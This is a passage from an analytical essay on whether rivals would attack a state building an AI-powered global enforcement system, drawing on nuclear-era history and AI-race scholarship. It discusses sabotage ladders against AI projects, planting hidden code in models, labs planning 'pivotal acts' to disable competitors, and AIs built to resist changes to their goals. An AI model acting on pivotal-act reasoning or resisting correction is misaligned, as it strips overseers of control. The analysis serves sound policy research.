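The Soviet Union never attacked to stop the research. The shield was many years away and might never have worked, the Soviet Union could have built more missiles to overwhelm it, and an attack on the United States would have been suicidal. Missile defence is thus good evidence that a protective system can frighten a rival, but little evidence that a frightened rival will attack.

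### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have gone further against weaker opponents. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. His count predates the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Most of the attacks he describes took place during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies raided a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, for example, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s.

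Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 fit the theory much more closely. In both cases Israel destroyed a reactor it regarded as the centre of a future nuclear weapons programme, and no general war followed. Each target was a single site, and neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Governments have also considered many attacks that they did not make:

| State that considered attacking | Target | Date |
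|---|---|---|
| United States | Soviet Union | 1950s |
| United States | China | Early 1960s |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 |
| Soviet Union | China | 1969 |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 |

Fuhrmann says the United States refrained from attacking China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because it feared international condemnation.

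*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, is a statistical study of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It found that states were more likely to attack when they expected the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in some other way. It challenges the idea that fear of retaliation or condemnation holds states back, finding that they will accept substantial consequences to stop a programme that seriously threatens them. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* records that other researchers reproduced the estimated effect of a history of violent conflict from the original data, which confirms the calculation but not the interpretation.

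The statistics and the histories can be reconciled. Both suggest that a government will accept severe consequences if it thinks its survival is at stake, though Fuhrmann's cases suggest that some consequences are still too severe. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, defended the 1981 raid by saying that Iraqi bombs would have brought another Holocaust. The United States had less to fear from a Chinese bomb, because it could still deter China after China had one.

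An enforcement system would give a rival a stronger reason to attack than any new nuclear power has given the United States, because its completion would leave the rival with no deterrent. But unlike the states behind these programmes, the builder would probably already have nuclear weapons, which would discourage an attack. Fuhrmann mentions only one strike on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear facilities, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant during the 1991 Gulf War and missed.

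### Bertrand Russell and the American monopoly

Between 1945 and 1948, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use the American monopoly on atomic bombs before it ended. He wanted a world government with enough force to prevent wars, and he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) quotes a December 1947 speech in which Russell imagined a powerful alliance offering Russia a choice between joining on the alliance's terms and going to war. Russell was inclined to think Russia would give way. If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war, provided it came soon.

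His reasoning was close to Fearon's, since he feared a bad peace as well as a later war. In an Amsterdam lecture that October, reported by the news agency NZPA, he predicted that the Soviet government would start making demands once it had a store of atomic bombs.

Scholars still argue about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins says Russell did advocate it, but only conditionally, and notes that in public he generally expected the threat to succeed. In a private letter of May 1948, however, Russell wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he did not, because he proposed a threat in order to prevent a war. In 1953 Russell said that people had got the idea that he advocated preventive war from slanderous press reports, but when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether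 he had advocated it, he replied, according to The Spectator (1996), "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

The distinction would have mattered less in Moscow, where the choice was between war and an enforcer dominated by the other side. Russell thought the Soviet Union could keep its socialist system and would give up only the right to arm itself and make war. This resembles the narrow remit in modern proposals and has the same weakness, because once the Soviet Union had disarmed, it could not have made the world government keep to that remit.

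Others at the time made less dangerous proposals. Albert Einstein wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join a world government and, if it refused, to start without it while still aiming to bring it in later. The American diplomat George Kennan recommended patient containment and warned that public threats could make it impossible for the Soviet government to back down.

After a talk at Westminster School in November 1948, Bertrand Russell said that if Soviet aggression continued, there were three possibilities: war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. The Soviet Union tested its bomb the following August, but none of the three happened, and the two sides deterred each other until the Soviet Union collapsed. They may have been lucky, but a preventive war in 1948 would have killed enormous numbers of people to avoid a war that didn't happen. A rival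 could make the same mistake by attacking an enforcement system before it is finished, though the rival could not count on deterrence to protect it once the system was complete.

### Why preventive wars are rare

Fearon suspects that fear of a rival's growing strength rarely causes a war by itself, though he quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 accepted a serious risk of war with Russia partly because they feared its future strength, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria have its way against Serbia. An attack on an enforcement project might begin similarly, with sabotage or a blockade by a government that expected the builder to give in.

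A commitment problem need not lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads.

The simple model also leaves out most of what a worried government can do. It can look for allies, build up its own forces or start a similar project, and any of these may raise the share it can expect later. The model also treats victory as final, but a raid may only cause a delay. Allied bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1943 and set production back by a few months. An attacker that must destroy many sites, some of them hidden, has a smaller chance of success than Israel had against one reactor in Syria.

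Moral and political objections also weigh against attacking. In April 1950, after the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, the US government policy paper NSC-68 rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It said that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive", and that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt the war was just. It also said it was doubtful that victory would produce a satisfactory international order. A state that destroyed an enforcement project would still have to deal with the builder and with anyone else who could start another.

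A rising state can sometimes remove a rival's reason to attack it. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. The builder of an enforcer might likewise give up some of its strength, but it would have to find a way to guarantee the rival's share once the system is finished.

The threat of a preventive war may sometimes make the war unnecessary. The political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most very large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If a rival can see that decision being made, it can threaten to attack, and the other side may never start building. Secrecy makes this deterrence less reliable. The rival might discover the project too late to make a threat, or might bomb a harmless laboratory after mistaking it for part of the project.

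## How likely war is in a race for decisive AI power

An AI that could police the whole world would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over every other state, so rivals would have the same reasons to attack it as any other AI that would give such an advantage. Researchers have debated at length whether the United States and China might go to war over an AI of this kind, and their debate is the best available evidence on whether states would fight over an enforcement system.

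The evidence is still thin because no state has attacked another to stop it from winning a race for AI. People who debate the risk rely on arguments, simple models, war games and comparisons with nuclear weapons. The nearest real event was on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iran was responding to a military operation called Epic Fury. The strikes show that armies now treat data centres as targets, but they do not show that anyone would start a war to destroy one.

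### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that races towards ASI alone, because they will fear for their survival if it succeeds. If every power expects this, none will dare to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They expect the threat of sabotage to exist without any agreement, whereas under Plan A each country would agree to let the other threaten its new data centres.

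Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists what China might do to an American project, from the mildest step to the most severe:

1. Cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of new models.
2. Sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring American criminals to cut cables.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
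5. Tactical nuclear strikes on the same kinds of target.
6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country.

China could escalate through these steps gradually. Delaney thinks each step would show how serious China was and leave time to negotiate before the next one. Few people would call the first two steps a war, so predicting that states will sabotage each other's AI projects is not quite the same as predicting that they will fight.

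Delaney divides the argument into three premises and estimates the probability of each. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had ASI. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected this, would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that the standoff would work roughly as predicted.

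The same figures imply about a 42% chance of damaging Chinese attacks, and about a 17% chance of attacks after which the United States refuses to back down. A war would be most likely to start in that second case, though much of the 17% might involve only hackers and saboteurs. These are one person's estimates, and the premises affect one another. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

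### Could AI defeat a nuclear power?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions that ASI must meet to give the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage. It has to increase military power very suddenly, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. It also has to prevent a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. They assume ASI would meet both conditions, because people who want the United States to race assume the same, and then examine what follows.

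James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems explains why a declining state might attack, doubts the second condition. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, he argues that a state with AGI, or even superintelligence, could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying its rival's weapons first or intercepting nearly all of them in flight, and that neither is likely to work.

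To disarm a well-prepared rival, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. If this took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, they would all work only about 37% of the time. For a 99% chance of complete success, each step would have to work 99.999% of the time, and the attacker would have to achieve this without rehearsing the whole attack. Spare equipment would help with breakdowns, but not with failing to find a submarine.

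Hacking might disable the rival's command system for a while. Fearon expects nuclear states to respond by disconnecting more of that system from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. He thinks a perfect shield against nuclear weapons would be even harder to achieve than a disarming attack. The rival could get past a shield with missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it worried about American defences.

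Fearon also points out that some limits apply to any computer. For example, no AI could predict which route a general will choose if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. Wealth would not guarantee decisive power either. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its enemies, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country that AGI had made enormously rich would face the same nuclear risk if it invaded.

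He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a rival's leaders, though he considers mass mind control fanciful. He also asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people guessing whether ASI could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

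This reply justifies some humility about what ASI could do, but it gives no positive reason to think ASI could find every submarine. Delaney agrees with Fearon about the practical difficulty, and expects that even an ingenious attack would probably leave a rival with dozens of warheads. Fearon's case is weaker on timing, because his countermeasures take years to build and a very sudden leap in AI might not leave enough time.

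If Fearon is right, a nuclear power has much less reason to start a preventive war over AI. But an enforcement system would then lack the first of its three features, the ability to overpower everyone it polices, and could police the nuclear powers only as far as they allowed. For example, searching a laboratory in Russia against the Russian government's wishes would risk a nuclear attack on the cities of the system's owner.

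Even if nuclear weapons were no obstacle, a lead in AI would take work to exploit. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons and influence, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. An enforcement system needs enormous numbers of sensors and armed machines, so its builder would still have a great deal of this work to do once the AI was ready, which would give rivals more time to respond.

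### Would leaders believe in the danger soon enough?

A government might attack because it feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, even if such an advantage were impossible. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how near it is or what it will do. Fearon's argument can therefore help prevent war only if worried governments accept it.

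*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), later retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines the variables that shape the pressure to attack. The newsletter Import AI quotes its finding that attack is most likely if leaders hold certain beliefs. The reasons in the second column follow from the logic of commitment problems.

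| What leaders believe | Why it increases the pressure to attack |
|---|---|
| AGI will cause explosive economic growth | The rival will be able to outspend everyone else |
| AGI will give a decisive military advantage | The rival will be able to impose its terms |
| These changes will come quickly | Gradual concessions cannot keep pace with the shift in power |
| The first state to have AGI will keep its lead | Waiting offers no chance to catch up |

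A permanent enforcement system would encourage all of these beliefs except perhaps the first. The last belief would be nearly certain, because the builder would have designed the system to keep its lead.

Import AI argues that a government that takes warnings about powerful AI seriously may regulate its own companies more carefully, but also gains a motive to attack another country's. Most people would say that governments should be warned anyway, but according to the newsletter, that answer is not conclusive.

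Rendall and colleagues think ignorance has probably reduced the risk of war so far, because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That protection is weakening. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and he and Xi have agreed to talks on superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues expect the danger to rise sharply if one country could see that the other's best AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion. An explosion inside a closed laboratory would not alarm other countries until its results appeared. They say the early stages are arguably under way, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of building AI. It is less clear whether a foreign government could tell these early stages from ordinary rapid progress.

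War may be less likely if AI improves either very suddenly or very slowly. If the improvement were sudden, China might not notice until it was too late to act, and if it were slow, China could probably keep up and would have nothing to prevent. Delaney expects something in between, with AI improving over months or years, which would give China time to see the danger. He adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could watch American companies closely and still misjudge what it saw. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming more important to Beijing's AI policy, though the goal does not guide Chinese developers' work as it does Silicon Valley's.

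Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not realise how important ASI is, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide the project, but this would be very difficult because the project needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

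Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, thinks the most dangerous situation is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer, since both sides would know what to expect. This is reasonable for AI that mainly makes countries richer, but openness about an enforcement system could remove a rival's last doubts about attacking.

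### Could an attack stop the project?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack.

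Delaney thinks an attack is more likely to succeed. Because advanced computing is concentrated in relatively few places, he thinks a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons. China could also plant hidden code in American models, or just claim that it had, so that the American military no longer trusted them. The United States could move its computers underground or spread the training of a model across many sites, but this would take time and might let China catch up. As a last resort, China could set American AI back by years with a few high-altitude nuclear explosions.

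According to Mueller, an attacker could strike whichever target is weakest among the laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations and researchers, so a defender would have to protect them all. Protection from attack also conflicts with secrecy. Katzke and Futerman note that a project concentrated in one heavily guarded place is harder to spy on but easier to destroy in a single attack.

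They see a further dilemma for the leading country, because its rivals can keep pace if they can steal its models but have more reason to attack if they can't. Theft might therefore help keep the peace, though only among states that can run the stolen models. A copy of the AI at the centre of an enforcement system would be of limited use to a country without the sensors, drones and factories the system needs.

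Because there is no clear threshold, the United States could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney thinks uncertainty can still deter, and gives the example of Russia, which is cautious partly because it does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft. An enforcement system might provide clearer thresholds than a research project, such as the first deployment of armed machines abroad, but by then an attack might come too late.

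### Would anyone risk nuclear war?

Both countries leading the race have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless, such as training a computer model. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage.

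Katzke and Futerman think a state might persuade itself that it could keep the fighting limited by starting with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, betting that the victim would not respond with nuclear missiles. They cite a war game about a race for ASI in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war. Like the war games about Plan A, this one is only weak evidence of what governments would do.

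Nuclear weapons probably deter the most severe attacks on Delaney's ladder much better than the mildest. As Mueller points out, some attacks must be too small for a nuclear response to be believable, and neither side knows exactly where that threshold lies. A victim may also be unable to prove who cut a cable or corrupted a training run. A state fairly sure of escaping blame would have little reason to fear retaliation.

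Some American analysts are now openly discussing the use of force. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that a CNAS report suggested such strikes to prevent China from reaching AGI first. It also records that many people criticised the idea as reckless. CNAS's executive summary makes a milder recommendation, an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. Chinese planners could reasonably find even the exercise alarming.

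A war over Taiwan might also spread to AI projects. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting. Delaney notes that once China and the United States were at war over Taiwan, an attack on data centres would seem a much smaller step. Armed forces could also miscalculate, because AI is harder to count than missiles. Each side might think it was ahead, and one might enter a war without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

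Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is plausible, since a state that already has AGI knows what the AGI can do and can use it in the attack. It suggests that the builder of an enforcement system might be the more likely aggressor. A builder that wanted a permanent system would have to stop anyone else from making a second one, and would be tempted to act early, while the second one was still weak.

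| | Is a decisive advantage possible? | Would rivals believe in it in time? | Could an attack stop it? | Would rivals risk nuclear war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Yes | Yes | Yes | The threat of sabotage should make it unnecessary |
| Katzke and Futerman | They assume so | Yes; hiding the project would probably fail | Perhaps, with a limited strike | Perhaps, if they thought the war would stay limited |
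| Delaney | Nuclear weapons make it less likely | Probably, at about 70% | Probably for some time | They would probably start with milder attacks |
| Rendall and colleagues | Nobody can predict this well | Only if an intelligence explosion is visible | Unclear | Unlikely, but possible in that case |
| Fearon | Very unlikely against a well-armed nuclear state | Leaders may believe in it wrongly | He sees too little danger to justify trying | More likely in a crisis than as a planned step |

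A planned war between nuclear powers requires a "yes" to every question in the table. If each answer had a 50% chance of being "yes", given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. That makes Burdette and Demelash's judgement reasonable. This reasoning doesn't cover covert sabotage, which needs much less conviction, or a war that starts over Taiwan. The answers could also shift towards "yes" together, because a visible intelligence explosion would make a decisive advantage seem more possible, more urgent and more likely to justify a terrible risk.

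### Could the dangers stop the race?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build ASI undermines itself. If ASI is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a rival has reason to attack before it is finished. An AI that can overpower every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to get so far ahead makes losing control more likely. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A state would have to avoid all three dangers to win the race.

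They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. They reject the usual view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs below, the first number in each pair goes to the state whose choice is on the left.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
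|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. The state should hold back if q is more than 1/9, or about 11%. With so low a threshold, even poor inspections could provide enough trust. The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, however:

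| Change to the payoffs | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|
| None | More than 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 9 | More than 50% |
| Holding back while the rival races is worth −20 | More than 72% |
| That outcome and racing together are both worth −20 | Any chance above zero |
| Racing alone is worth 11 | No chance is high enough |

Much therefore depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race. Katzke and Futerman say that a state fears nothing more than being at an enemy's mercy, which suggests that the value of being left behind should be below 0. But they also think a race could end in war or in AI that nobody controls, which would make racing nearly as bad. Someone will want strong proof of a rival's restraint if they fear a foreign enforcer much more than an uncontrolled AI, but hardly any if they fear both equally.

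Their own example shows how a cautious government could still choose to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of an ASI it builds. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it considers equally bad. It would then build the ASI. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the choice.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show when each picture of the race applies. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and each chooses between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x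 of finishing first, where x is below one half. Both countries accelerate whatever the other does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, this gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and end up with 50 each on average, instead of the 60 each they would have had at the normal pace. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate first. But each would accelerate if it expected the other to, so the danger alone does not guarantee that they hold back.

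An enforcement system would widen the gap between winner and loser, which makes a race more likely in the model. It might also raise c by making war more likely, which would make a race less likely. The formula cannot show which effect is larger. The model also gives both countries the same c, whereas in a real war one country might expect to fare much better than the other.

In a second version, the countries choose again in every round and earn a return from ordinary AI until AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Suppose accelerating still brings a country a gain of 16 and a loss of 10, but the normal pace earns 1 more in each round without AGI. If both countries stick to one pace throughout, the normal pace is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below one in seven. Restraint would so become harder to sustain as AGI came closer, which is also when rivals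 would be most afraid of losing.

Neither version lets a country attack. In another model of the race, from Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI, and finds that they could create conditions for the two sides to cooperate. Sabotage could destroy those conditions in practice, because a government whose data centres keep failing has little reason to believe its rival's promises.

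## Whether the builder could make itself trusted

A builder that meant no harm would have to convince its rivals of that before they decided to attack. The project makes this harder, because people tend to fear anyone who plans to stop everybody else by force, whatever the reason.

### Pivotal acts

Some people who worry about AI think the first group to build a safe AGI should immediately use it to shut down every other AGI project, which they call a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that merely planning one does harm. His examples include hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, and threatening to do such things.

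A laboratory with this plan has to hire people who can tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to avoid working with it and its own staff to distrust one another as the team grows. Once the laboratory has a powerful AI, it will want to act before competitors can defend themselves, which makes rash decisions likely. Departing employees will also tell others about the plan. Competitors who hear about it will fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they will race harder and take more risks.

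Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he doesn't think this means the first group to build AGI has to stop the others itself. Well before it has AGI, that group will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who would then help regulate the technology. He also thinks humanity should have some way to shut down a runaway AI, such as devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them.

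One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People mostly favour pivotal acts because they don't expect the United Nations or anyone else to act in time. Critch answered a similar worry by pointing out that disasters involving very powerful AI were becoming easier for everyone to imagine, so people who had given up on persuading institutions should think again before advocating force. The talks on superintelligence that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 suggest he was partly right, although the two governments have not agreed on any rules.

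*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch's follow-up, recommends spreading the work over many people and institutions. One of its examples is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected the process sounded less frightening than a pivotal act only because its description was vague. That seems fair, because such a network would be an enforcement system that somebody would have to command.

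Another participant argued that renouncing pivotal acts makes a group less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may not make the world less likely to suffer one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators prevented harm from unreliable tests by blocking them, but the lack of testing did much more harm. This participant also wanted people to be able to discuss pivotal acts openly, since a group that turned out to need one would do worse if it had to improvise. A critic replied that the idea of pivotal acts narrows people's attention to single dramatic acts, when many small changes might together be enough.

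Critch's predictions are plausible, but he offers no data for them. How much weight they deserve depends on how likely disaster is otherwise. Yudkowsky's institute has since moved closer to what Critch wanted. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would make a coalition led by the United States and China responsible for stopping it.

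### Promises that cost something

Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which the United States is already on course for a decisive strategic advantage and wants to convince its adversaries that it won't use it to threaten their survival. They call such a threat "trampling", and the policy of credibly ruling it out "restraint". They think restraint would serve the United States' own interests, because a preventive war against it would be extremely damaging even if it won. Reassurances would have to cover companies as well as the government. Chinese military researchers treated the AlphaGo program's mastery of Go as a sign of American state power, although a company, DeepMind, had built it.

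An aggressive government can make the same promises as a restrained one, so promises alone are weak evidence of its intentions. To be credible, a signal has to be costly to the sender. The four kinds of costly signal differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later conduct.

| Signal | When the builder pays | Example | Can it prevent an attack on the builder? |
|---|---|---|---|
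| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that it cannot break without losing its reputation | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain |

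Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. One is the "power shift" problem, in which penalties that look severe today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they gained from it. Other states normally punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later, but a state that dominates them all no longer needs their cooperation.

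The "type shift" problem is that intentions change. New leaders take office, and the prospect of total power may corrupt current ones. Reagan reminded Gorbachev that the United States had not abused its nuclear monopoly, but that was evidence only of past conduct.

### What the models prove

The appendices to Patell and Guest's paper model these arguments as a game. The builder is either restrained and gains nothing from trampling its rival, or aggressive and gains V_D from doing so. The rival doesn't know which. The builder chooses a signal of size m, and the rival then decides whether to attack. Each side loses c in a war, but the rival loses V_B, which is more than c, if the builder tramples it. If the rival doesn't attack, the builder gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

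Suppose V_D is 100 and c is 20. Restrained and aggressive builders would both pay a sunk cost of 10 to avoid a war, so paying it doesn't show which type a builder is. If the sunk cost were 30, a restrained builder would fight instead, because the war costs it only 20, while an aggressive builder would still pay, because it expects to end up with 100 − 30 = 70. Aggressive builders have more to gain from avoiding an early war, so no sunk cost can identify the restrained ones. The same is true of instalment costs.

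Penalties for breaking a promise, and deposits that the builder loses if it does, can keep the peace when

V_D ≤ m

With the numbers above, the penalty has to be at least 100. Both kinds of builder then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on it without knowing which kind it faces.

The promise can distinguish the two kinds of builder only in a special case. An aggressive builder may fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will catch up and threaten it. Let r be the loss from that danger. If r is at least as large as c, and the penalty is at least V_D + c, or 120 here, an aggressive builder would rather fight at once than make the promise. Its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive, but would also lead to war.

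The last appendix allows intentions to change. If a restrained builder has a probability p of becoming aggressive before it gets its advantage, the rival holds back only if

p ≤ c/V_B

The rival can tolerate a 20% chance of such a change if it would lose 100 by being trampled, but only a 2% chance if it would lose 1,000. This assumes that a newly aggressive leader would ignore the penalty. A penalty larger than anything that leader could gain would still deter them, so the limit matters where penalties are smaller than that.

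Permanence makes the limit harder to meet, because the builder will have an endless series of leaders. If each four-year term brought an independent 2% chance of an aggressive leader, the cumulative chance would pass 20% in the twelfth term. Patell and Guest point out that reassurance may only have to last until rivals catch up or find another source of strength. The builder of a permanent enforcer cannot rely on this, because it intends never to let them catch up.

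The rival doesn't need complete reassurance, however. In the earlier illustration, it held back if it expected about 0.22 of the yearly benefits. If an honest builder would leave it 0.35 and a dishonest one 0.05, it could accept up to about a 43% chance that the builder was dishonest. Patell and Guest also think restraint is much more feasible if adversaries are unsure what the United States can do and wants to do. Small measures could then determine whether the rival holds back.

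They suggest combining several measures. The government could appoint people with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and write that principle into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and more say over first strikes. Any such law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by machines might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. Such measures can also backfire, because rivals may take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the weapons are nearly ready.

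### Removing the option to attack

A penalty discourages the builder from attacking but leaves it able to do so. Patell and Guest's more ambitious idea is a "foreclosure guarantee", which removes the option. The builder might guarantee that its AIs lack the abilities they would need to overpower anyone, such as designing decisive new weapons, or that they would refuse to use those abilities, even under orders. An enforcement system could offer only the guarantee of refusal, since it must be able to overpower everyone to work.

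Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse to design weapons. Rivals would also have to be sure that the builder had no secret AI without this safeguard, which might require them to track much of its computing power. An AI that refused to design weapons could still contribute to ordinary research that people then turned into weapons. Since AIs increasingly help to build their successors, the safeguard would also have to carry over to each new generation.

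Each AI might agree to help build only successors with the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this would probably mean preventing people from changing the AIs' goals, although many researchers consider the ability to change them essential for avoiding accidents. To prove its good intentions, a builder would therefore have to make them permanent, and could no longer easily correct a mistake in how it had written them down. The same technique could also lock in malicious principles.

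### Escrow, active shields and automatic degradation

Patell and Guest describe three devices that might make stronger promises possible, all of them far outside current policy.

The simplest way for the builder to make itself trusted is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the builder loses if it breaks its word. If the builder got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait for that date and then attack. If the United States were the builder, it could avoid this problem by depositing AI chips, which it could keep abroad indefinitely and use remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone.

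Making the deposit large enough is harder. Suppose the United States deposited a tenth of its yearly output, and AI then made its economy grow by 30% a year. After ten years the deposit would be worth only about 0.7% of yearly output. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. A builder strong enough to overpower a rival might also take its deposit back by force, though it would have to strike the rival and the holder at once.

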